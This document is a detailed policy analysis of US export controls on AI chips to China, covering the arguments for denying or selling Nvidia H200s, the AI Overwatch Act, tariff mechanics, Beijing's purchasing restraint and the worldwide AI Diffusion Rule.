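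The claim that AI will decide national power is a forecast that nobody can yet test, though its supporters tend to state it as fact. When Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, announced progress on his chip bill in July 2026, he said of the AI race that "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, went further and said that whoever controls the chips "will control the future of national and economic security" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, 2025).

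Another sponsor, Keith Self, claimed more modestly that the chips used to train leading models "can just as easily power military targeting, mass surveillance, and cyber operations". This is easier to defend, because it depends only on AI being useful to an army. But it justifies only keeping chips from the Chinese military, and most of the would-be buyers are internet companies. Supporters of denial answer that the United States cannot sell to these companies without also supplying the military. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who examined the January 2026 rule requiring Chinese customers to screen their own users. They found "significant verification challenges", because chips can change hands once they are inside China and the likeliest buyers have documented ties to the military. The Defense Department lists one of these buyers, Tencent,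 as a Chinese military company. McGuire concluded that no policy on chip exports to China can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security".

The claim that computing power is the limiting factor is empirical. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in President Trump's first term, calls China's shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he relied partly on Chinese sources. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of a lack of computing power. Statements from Chinese experts show what informed people in China believe, but they don't measure how much a shortage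 weakens a model.

American and allied control of the supply is the best established of the five premises, at least for now. But the United States shares that control with the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and Chinese manufacturers are working to replace what all three supply. Whether denial keeps China behind depends on how many chips Chinese companies can smuggle, rent or make, which researchers can estimate. The claim that being ahead makes anyone safer rests mostly on judgement.

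The premises also have to hold at the same time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei predicted that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that China was several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years. On that timetable, a temporary advantage in chips comes when it matters most. Someone who expects AI to change economies and armies over several decades has much less reason to accept the argument, because by then China may have its own supply.

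### What each exported chip adds

Opponents of H200 sales care about the margin, which is how much computing power the sales would add to what China would otherwise get. Let D be China's own output of AI chips in a year and E the chips it imports. Let S be the domestic output that Chinese factories lose because customers buy imports instead. The sales then multiply China's new supply by

(D + E − S) ÷ D

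According to Khawam, even with the January 2026 rule's limit on shipments, China could buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice the output that analysts expected from Chinese factories in 2026. If that output is also measured in H200-equivalents, it comes to about 450,000. At a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 per H200, this is 7.1 billion TPP, or roughly as much as 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

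One million H200s, slightly more than the limit, would provide 15.8 billion TPP. Estimates of Chinese output vary, so the table also gives the result for other values of D, with S set to zero.

| China's own output in a year | Own output (billion TPP) | With one million H200s (billion TPP) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 3.6 | 19.4 | 5.4 |
| The estimate (450,000 H200-equivalents) | 7.1 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
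| Twice the estimate | 14.2 | 30.1 | 2.1 |
| Four times the estimate | 28.5 | 44.3 | 1.6 |

A million H200s would thus more than triple the new computing power China gets in a year. The increase shrinks as domestic output grows, but even if that output were four times the estimate, the sales would raise the total by more than half.

Setting S at zero assumes that Chinese factories sell everything they can make, whatever the country imports. This is plausible while chips are scarce, and Khawam mentions reports that Beijing makes companies buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. But even if imports displaced every domestic chip for a year, China would still have 15.8 billion TPP instead of 7.1 billion, 2.2 times as much. Sales on this scale would therefore strengthen Chinese AI in the short run, even if they ruined Chinese chipmakers, so the argument for selling has to rest on their effects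 in later years.

Khawam also writes that 900,000 H200s would be enough to train models at least as good as the best American ones of early 2026. This is plausible, because at 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^27 operations in three months, 28 times the threshold above which American developers had to report a training run under President Biden's executive order. But the chips would have to be in one cluster or a few closely connected ones, and in practice several competing companies would share them and use many of them to answer customers' requests.

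Sales may also fall short of the limit. When Khawam wrote in March 2026, Beijing had told large companies to pause their H200 orders and then approved some with conditions, while American licensing terms delayed shipments. McGuire thought China's reluctance was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because its companies badly needed the chips.

In December 2025, researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared possible H200 exports with the American lead in newly made computing power. They concluded that large sales would remove much of that lead. Unlike the table, their comparison covers the ratio between the two countries' computing power, which is what denial aims to protect. Exports add to China's computing power, and they also reduce America's if they take chips from American buyers.

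Banks made that argument in 2025 for an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. He wanted to stop exports whenever there was "a backlog or demand for those chips in the United States first" (Washington Technology, 2025, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*).

High-bandwidth memory shows how this could happen. An H200 uses six stacks of it, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 uses eight stacks of the same generation. The memory in a million H200s would therefore be enough for 750,000 B200s, with a combined TPP of about 27 billion. If memory were the only limit on production, the United States would give up 27 billion TPP to supply China with 15.8 billion. This is the worst case, because selling chips that Nvidia already has in a warehouse doesn't reduce the supply to other buyers, and the January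 rule requires exporters to certify that American customers will not face shortages.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, the same month President Trump announced he would allow H200 sales. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act*, describing it as a process for Congress to oversee exports of sensitive chips to adversaries. The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Members could have voted for it simply to give Congress a role, so the vote does not show that the majority agreed with all five premises.

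Mast took the process from the law on arms sales. Since 1976 the government has had to notify Congress of major arms deals, usually 30 days in advance, and Congress can block a deal by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, according to Khawam, and none has ultimately stopped a sale.

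The process also gives Congress influence because the State Department informally shows planned arms sales to the committees before it notifies Congress, and usually waits if a senior member objects. Khawam doubts that chip sales would work this way, because the custom depends on goodwill and the Trump administration opposed the bill. In February 2025, the administration had gone ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a committee member's objection.

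Mast offered a revised text in June 2026 as an addition to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) divides data-centre chips into those that Congress may review and those that the Commerce Department must refuse to license. Applied to the chips in the current debate, its thresholds give these results:

| Chip | TPP | Treatment in the June 2026 text |
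|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Review, because its memory bandwidth is above 1,400 gigabytes per second |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | Review |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Review |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | Ban, because its TPP is 21,000 or more |
| A new chip as fast as the H200 | about 15,800 | Ban, because its maker first marketed it after 1 January 2026 |

The last row is meant to stop manufacturers from designing new chips to fit just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. But the thresholds for new chips are close to those of October 2023, so a chip with exactly the H20's TPP and performance density would still face review rather than a ban.

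For chips under review, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress the licence application and the buyer's name. It would also have to certify, among other things, that the buyer does not support the Chinese military or intelligence services, even indirectly, that the sale leaves enough chips and high-bandwidth memory for American customers, and that it will not harm the American advantage over China in total installed processing power. Any large sale narrows that advantage, so officials who read the last requirement literally could hardly approve one.

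Mast's bill would also cancel existing licences and stop new ones until the government has given Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy must determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones, which is the main factual dispute between supporters and opponents of selling to China.

Banks introduced a Senate version in April with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more senators from each party. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) uses the same chip thresholds. Its waiting-period clause requires 30 days' notice but leaves out the joint resolution.

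David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied "Correct" to a social media post that called Mast's bill an attack on presidential authority. Banks, a supporter of the president, says the bill writes Mr Trump's own restrictions into law. Both descriptions are partly right. The administration already normally refuses licences for Blackwell chips, so the ban would keep that policy in place. But the president could no longer reverse it, and he would have to defend each H200 sale to Congress.

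### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Few bills on a single subject pass both chambers, so supporters of chip controls have tried to attach theirs to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version for fiscal 2026, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

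A July 2026 news report republished by Banks's office (2026) said that the main Senate amendment to the defence bill would contain the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act on allied sales of chipmaking machines. The bill was in trouble for other reasons. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, as most Democrats voted against it in protest at the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before, but not to defend chip sales. When President Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, they publicly pressed him over export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

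House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three measures. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. According to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, the measures had gained momentum from a scandal at Nvidia over an affair between Huang and a former executive of the data-centre company Megaspeed. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

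McGuire told the two reporters that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. In January the committee's version had set the period at two years or more, as Bloomberg Government (2026) reported in *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win*. He also said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The department has had such a rule for large data centres since November, but a president can withdraw it without Congress's approval.

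None of this was law on 8 December 2026. The House expected to vote within days, and the Senate and the president still had to act. Until they do, what Nvidia may sell depends only on the export regulations. Even a large majority for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would be weak evidence of support for its chip measures, because the bill also covers warships, water projects and forest management.

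### What the lead is for

Critics of denial object that a lead has no value in itself. Jake Sullivan called in 2022 for as large a lead as possible, but did not say how large would be enough. Similarly, the June text of the AI Overwatch Act requires the government's strategy to explain how to "win the artificial intelligence race", but defines neither the race nor winning. Unless the lead has a purpose, officials cannot tell how much a further month of advantage is worth, how much they should accept in lost sales and Chinese hostility to get it, or when they could lift the controls.

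Many supporters of denial in Congress simply want to keep a useful military technology from a rival. Mast compares AI chips to weapons, and a government can refuse to sell fighter aircraft to an adversary without having a plan for its lead in aircraft. The argument is weaker for chips, because Chinese companies would use most of them for ordinary business, whereas fighter aircraft have hardly any civilian use.

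Amodei's answer, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that if autocracies fall a few years behind, democracies can build powerful AI more carefully and still stay comfortably ahead. This is probably the strongest reply, because it gives the lead a definite use and a rough size. But somebody has to decide to use the time for caution. American developers compete with one another as well as with China, and a ban on chip exports does nothing to slow the competition among them. Amodei's earlier essay on DeepSeek described a different use for the lead. AI systems may help to build better AI systems, so a country that is briefly ahead might make its lead last. A country trying to do this can't also slow down much.

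He has also argued that a lead would strengthen the democracies' position in negotiations. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed that a coalition of democracies first secure superiority in AI and then share its benefits with countries that accept the coalition's terms, until even its main adversaries would be better off joining than competing. For this to work, the coalition must eventually be able to offer what it has withheld. But the ban in the AI Overwatch Act allows no exceptions, not even the emergency waiver that presidents have for arms sales. Khawam calls the missing waiver arguably defensible, since no emergency would plausibly call for sending the best AI chips to China. He sees a strong case, though, for replacing the ban with congressional review. The president could then withdraw a proposed sale quietly if Congress objected, and no ban would stay in force after the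 reasons for it had gone.

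## The case for selling: keep Chinese developers on American chips

Supporters of selling want American companies to supply China with good AI chips, though not the best ones, so that Chinese developers keep building on American hardware and software. The most prominent are Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary. Large sales would immediately increase China's computing power, so their case depends on later benefits.

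Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that China would be allowed to buy only the fourth-best American chip, but enough of them to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

### How selling is supposed to work

Most of the reliance would come from software. Nvidia has offered its programming platform, CUDA, for free since 2007 and designs it for its own chips. A researcher training a model usually writes in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes the heavy arithmetic to routines that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for each chip. A company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips needs equivalents of those routines. It must also rewrite any that its own engineers wrote for CUDA, then work out why training runs that used to succeed now fail or run slowly. Developers who stay with CUDA add tools and fixes that others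 can use, which makes Nvidia's chips more attractive to later buyers.

Huang has often said that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they had to work on Ascend chips, the models they publish would run best on those chips, and a company in Brazil or Indonesia that downloaded one would have a reason to buy from Huawei. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

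Sacks argued in 2025 that if Nvidia leaves China, Huawei gets all of the country's demand and can use the income to grow and compete abroad. A guaranteed home market helps a new chipmaker recover the high cost of designing a chip, and its early customers find the faults. But imports weaken Huawei only if they take customers from it. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an extra Nvidia H200 goes to a buyer Huawei could not have supplied.

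Sales to China also pay for American research, but this once strong argument for selling is now much weaker because Nvidia has grown so much. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in China and Hong Kong, more than the $12.9 billion it spent on research and development worldwide. For the three months to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating expenses, including research, of $9.2 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same period, so it could double its research budget without selling anything to China.

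Finally, supporters argue that the United States stays ahead if it sells only older chips. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which has been followed by Blackwell and now Vera Rubin. One Blackwell B200 equals about 2.3 H200s in total processing performance (TPP). The B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and the H200 at 700, so matching a B200's performance with H200s takes about 60% more electricity. A buyer with enough money and electricity can overcome this disadvantage by installing more chips, so selling older chips protects the American lead only if the number sold is limited.

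### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration first stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 by telling the company in April 2025 that the chip needed a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and components it could no longer use. Three months later the government reversed itself and assured the company that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

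In exchange for permission to sell the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to pay the government 15% of their revenue from those sales. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down.

By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, pointing to calls in Congress for tracking devices in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The *Financial Times* reported in August that senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and the US government's 15% share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

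On 8 December 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told Xi Jinping he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States, and that AMD and Intel could expect the same terms. He excluded Blackwell and Rubin. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, the chip Lutnick had described as fourth-best five months earlier. If the aim is to keep developers away from Huawei, the increase makes sense, because developers won't come to depend on a chip they don't want. But this reasoning sets no fixed limit on what to sell, since the American chips on offer would have to improve as Chinese chips do.

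### What an exporter has to prove

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the decision into a regulation on 15 January 2026. The regulation made chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X eligible for case-by-case review. According to the bureau's summary, the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States that day. To qualify for this review, an exporter must certify several things about the chip, the American market and the customer.

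The exporter reports the chip's processing performance, memory capacity and bandwidth, speed of links to other chips and power consumption, and explains any changes since launch. The laboratory test before export is meant to stop a manufacturer from sending China a faster chip than the licence describes.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American buyers. TSMC makes the H200 and the B200 on closely related processes, so Nvidia could probably certify the second point much more easily for H200s already in stock than for new ones.

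The volume cap compares the two countries' purchases of the same model. If U is the total TPP of that model shipped to American customers for use in the United States since it went on sale, and C is the total exported to China and Macau, then

C ≤ 0.5 × U

Under the rule, China can have at most a third of the two countries' combined supply of a chip model. The estimate that China could buy nearly 900,000 H200s implies that American customers had received about 1.8 million. The cap depends on total past shipments to American customers, so it rises only while they keep buying the model, and many now want Blackwell or Rubin chips instead. Each model has its own cap, so buying AMD's MI325X doesn't reduce the number of H200s China can buy.

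The conditions on customers are the most intrusive. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work, and describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its users. It must also list everyone who will rent the chips remotely and who is in, or has a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. A Chinese cloud company that wants H200s must therefore disclose much of its customer list to the US government.

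If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify a promise that neither the buyer nor its renters will transfer the parameters of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a renter from publishing an open-weight model, since publication gives the parameters to everyone. Several leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, release models this way.

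The bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. A single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so the number of applications is a poor measure of the volume of trade. With so few applications, officials could examine each deal closely, but much of what they examined would be assurances from companies in China.

### Why the payment takes the form of an import tariff

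The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo instead of the services the exporter used. A 15% share of export revenue looks much like such a tax. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids fees for licence applications. The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay voluntarily. When Nvidia reported its results in late August 2025, the government had not published a regulation on the 15%, and Nvidia warned investors that the arrangement might lead to lawsuits.

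The Constitution does allow taxes on imports, which is probably why the government chose a different route for the H200. On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under a law that lets him restrict imports on national security grounds. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the tariff as in effect carrying out his promise that 25% of H200 sales would go to the United States. It fits together with the bureau's rule as follows:

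1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it into the United States and pays 25% of its import value.
3. The laboratory tests samples there.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its licence.

Nvidia can't avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, because the relaxed licence policy covers only exports from the United States.

The proclamation taxes chips in two narrow categories. The first has a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200. The second has a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second, which fits the MI325X. The H20 falls outside both. Chips for large American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses are exempt. The tariff isn't limited to chips bound for China, so a company that sends H200s through the United States to an allied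 country also has to pay it.

A 25% tariff on imports also raises less than a 25% share of sales if a chip's declared value is below its sale price. If Nvidia declared a value of $18,000 for a chip that it then sold in China for $30,000, the government would collect $4,500, which is 15% of the sale price rather than the promised 25%.

The tariff carries some legal risk. Its exemptions cover so many domestic uses that it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported, and a court might treat it as a disguised export tax. But the companies that pay it also need licences from the same government, so they have little reason to sue.

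### Two million orders and few deliveries

Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, more than twice what the American cap allowed. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the orders were worth about $54 billion. Mayer Brown noted in January that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had reportedly told companies to buy them only if necessary. By 24 February, Nvidia had sold none to China under the new policy. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

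Beijing had just begun to relax its limits on buying H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported on 9 July that leading AI companies could apply to buy the chips if they stated how many they wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. Officials wanted companies to use the chips for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and had not given up on self-sufficiency.

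ByteDance and Tencent received the first Nvidia H200 chips in August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). The American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most had to stay outside mainland China. Many were therefore destined for Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. In late August Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026).

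On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said "we are no longer shipping" them and that the company's forecast included none. AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January licence policy was still in place in early December, but Nvidia had announced no plan to resume shipments under it.

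The company's own figures show how uneven its business in China has been:

| Period | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion, all products, including Hong Kong |
| February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement |
| May to July 2025 | No H20s |
| August to October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s |
| Late July to October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products |

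The last figure is 2.2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in that quarter. It leaves out computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. Technopolis News cites critics who trace as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China, which would be about $23 billion in the quarter. If the critics are roughly right, the licensed sales that Washington and Beijing argued over for a year were a small part of China's reliance on Nvidia.

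Reports of a stockpile are hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion sales figure. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who put the number of H200s held there at about 600,000. If the sales figure covered all of them, each chip would have cost $4,000, far below any reported price. At $27,000 a chip, it would cover about 90,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold or the estimate is too high. Far fewer chips had officially entered mainland China, where several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

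### Why Beijing turned the chips down

Offering American chips for sale has not so far led China to buy them in quantity. The two main explanations are that China's government was never going to accept dependence, or that it might have done so if earlier American controls had not destroyed its trust in American supply. Which one is right matters for policy, because a steady supply could eventually rebuild trust but could not change a settled aim of avoiding dependence.

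China's aim of semiconductor independence is older than the controls. It published a national plan for its chip industry and set up a state investment fund for it in 2014, the year before the United States put Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List. Sacks himself said in December 2025, days after President Trump's offer, that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted this independence. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

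Beijing tolerated heavy dependence on American chips for years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company once had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips and lost it because of the controls. He has an interest in blaming them, but Chinese companies did buy freely before 2022. Washington has since given customers reason to be cautious. Within four months in 2025, it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules, then allowed them again and demanded a share of the revenue. But China had few good chips of its own before 2022, so it may have tolerated dependence only because it had no alternative.

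The chips in Hong Kong are a better test. An H200 keeps working after an export ban, so a buyer who only fears losing its supplier should take delivery as fast as it can. Beijing instead held back chips that its companies wanted and Washington had already approved. Fear of an unreliable supplier doesn't explain this, though fear of hidden tracking or shut-off devices might. A simpler explanation is that Beijing wants to protect demand for Chinese processors, which also fits the instruction to use domestic chips for inference, where they compete best. Chris McGuire suggested in March that the reluctance was a negotiating tactic, but that looks weaker now because Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports in November.

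This undermines Sacks's argument in particular, because the United States cannot deny Huawei a protected market if the Chinese government protects that market. Lutnick's argument has a related problem, which is that dependence gives Washington leverage only if it can threaten to stop supplying chips, and Chinese officials who believe the threat have good reason to limit purchases. Lutnick gave them more reason by saying on television that dependence was the goal.

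Chinese companies have behaved differently from their government. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. A Reuters review from November 2026, *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI*, examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents. It found over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) of Chinese projects built around Nvidia's restricted chips, although this total includes buildings and plans that may not be carried out. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a list price of over $35 billion. Those orders are worth almost 15 times the licensed Hopper sales. Beijing could block them too, since it told companies in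 September 2025 to stop buying a similar Nvidia card.

Huang can fairly cite these purchases as proof that Chinese developers still rely heavily on CUDA. But they have continued to do so through four years of export controls, which weakens his warning that they will abandon American technology unless the United States sells them better chips.

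## The case for licensing computing power worldwide

Chinese companies can rent American AI chips in third countries or buy them there through shell companies. Some American officials therefore concluded that a policy toward China would have gaps unless it also covered those countries, and in January 2025 the Biden administration extended the policy to all of them. Supporters of worldwide licensing want the US government to decide how much computing power each country may import, and on what terms.

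Their other reason, which had less to do with China, was that some control over advanced AI might move to the countries that host large data centres. A government can inspect, regulate or seize a data centre on its territory, and people who work there are well placed to copy the models it runs. The Gulf states were offering money, land and electricity for very large sites. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes officials torn between the worry about losing control and the wish to sell widely, so that undecided countries would build on American rather than Chinese technology.

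The United Arab Emirates was the test case. From 2023 it needed a licence for AI chips, because American officials feared that Chinese institutions were using them remotely. The Emirati technology company G42 got Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. Microsoft and the administration both considered the deal a success, but officials could not repeat the process for every country seeking chips, so they wanted a standard procedure.

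### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule extended the licence requirement for data-centre chips in the stricter tier, 3A090.a, worldwide, but relaxed it for some countries.

Companies from eighteen partners could buy as many chips as they liked without a licence. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A buyer had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced closed models. The presumption of denial stayed in place for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The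 rest of the world, well over a hundred countries, formed a middle group whose imports the bureau would limit.

A country in the middle group could obtain chips in several ways. The limits below come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The last column converts them to H100 equivalents, using a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 per H100.

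| Who buys | Limit | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licence holders in a country together | 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government signs an agreement with Washington | Up to 1,580 million TPP | 100,000 |
| A validated national operator | 320,000 advanced chips over two years | 320,000 |
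| A validated operator from the United States or a partner country | 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one country | 70,000, if it owns a million |

Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle group. Polish companies without special status could together import 790 million TPP in three years, equivalent to 50,000 H100s or, because the limit was set in processing performance, only about 22,000 of the newer B200s. The bureau would normally approve applications until the total reached the cap and refuse them afterwards. With all 50,000 H100s in one cluster running at 40% of peak speed, a Polish developer could do 10^26 operations in about two months. The cap therefore allowed for training a very large model by the standards of early 2025, but not for keeping up as developers elsewhere built bigger clusters.

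Poland could have hosted far more chips than its cap allowed, because the bureau did not count small exempt orders or the chips of validated operators against it. One validated Polish operator could add 320,000 H100s, and an American cloud company with a million chips worldwide could add another 70,000. Including the chips under the cap, the total would be 440,000, nearly nine times the cap. Thirty unrelated buyers who each used the small-order exemption in full would import more in one year than the cap allowed in three.

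Officials meant to use these exceptions to influence foreign companies. To escape the cap, an operator had to accept the security requirements that the bureau listed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). These requirements covered the operator's owners, staff and suppliers, and included FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. According to Winter-Levy, a national operator also had to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance.

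Validated operators from the United States and the partner countries could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside those countries, and American operators had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Both limits follow from the concern about location and would have applied even to an operator with no Chinese customers.

### A licence for model weights

The bureau also required a licence for the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. No model met these conditions in January 2025, according to Winter-Levy. The bureau would normally deny such weights to companies from outside the United States and the eighteen partners. Companies from inside that group could store them in most of the world if the data centre met the security standards.

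An American cloud company could therefore have run a controlled model in its own secure data centre in Abu Dhabi, but could not normally have given an Emirati company a copy. The Emirati company could still have sent the model questions over the internet, because the requirement covered the weights and not the answers. The bureau also claimed authority over weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows that this included the weights of models that someone had further trained or modified.

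Open-weight models needed no licence, and neither did closed models less powerful than the best open one. Withholding a model makes little sense once anyone can download a better one. But several leading publishers of open-weight models are Chinese, so each stronger model they released might have exempted some American closed models from the requirement.

### Would caps send buyers to China?

The White House said it aimed to ensure "the world's AI runs on American rails". It argued that most buyers would find the new system easier than the old one, because the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to need no licence, and that large operators could get one approval instead of many. Several supporters of denying China access to computing power also backed the system. Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the House committee on China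 urged the administration to go ahead.

Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both stood to lose sales, but they also argued that if buyers in the middle group faced caps and paperwork, they would turn to Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, and China would end up with most of the world market.

Governments in the middle group had their own reasons to object. The group included India and 19 of NATO's 32 members. Ten European Union countries could buy freely and 17 could not, although the EU is meant to be a single market. Winter-Levy warned that foreign governments might see the security conditions as an attempt to impose American values and protect American companies.

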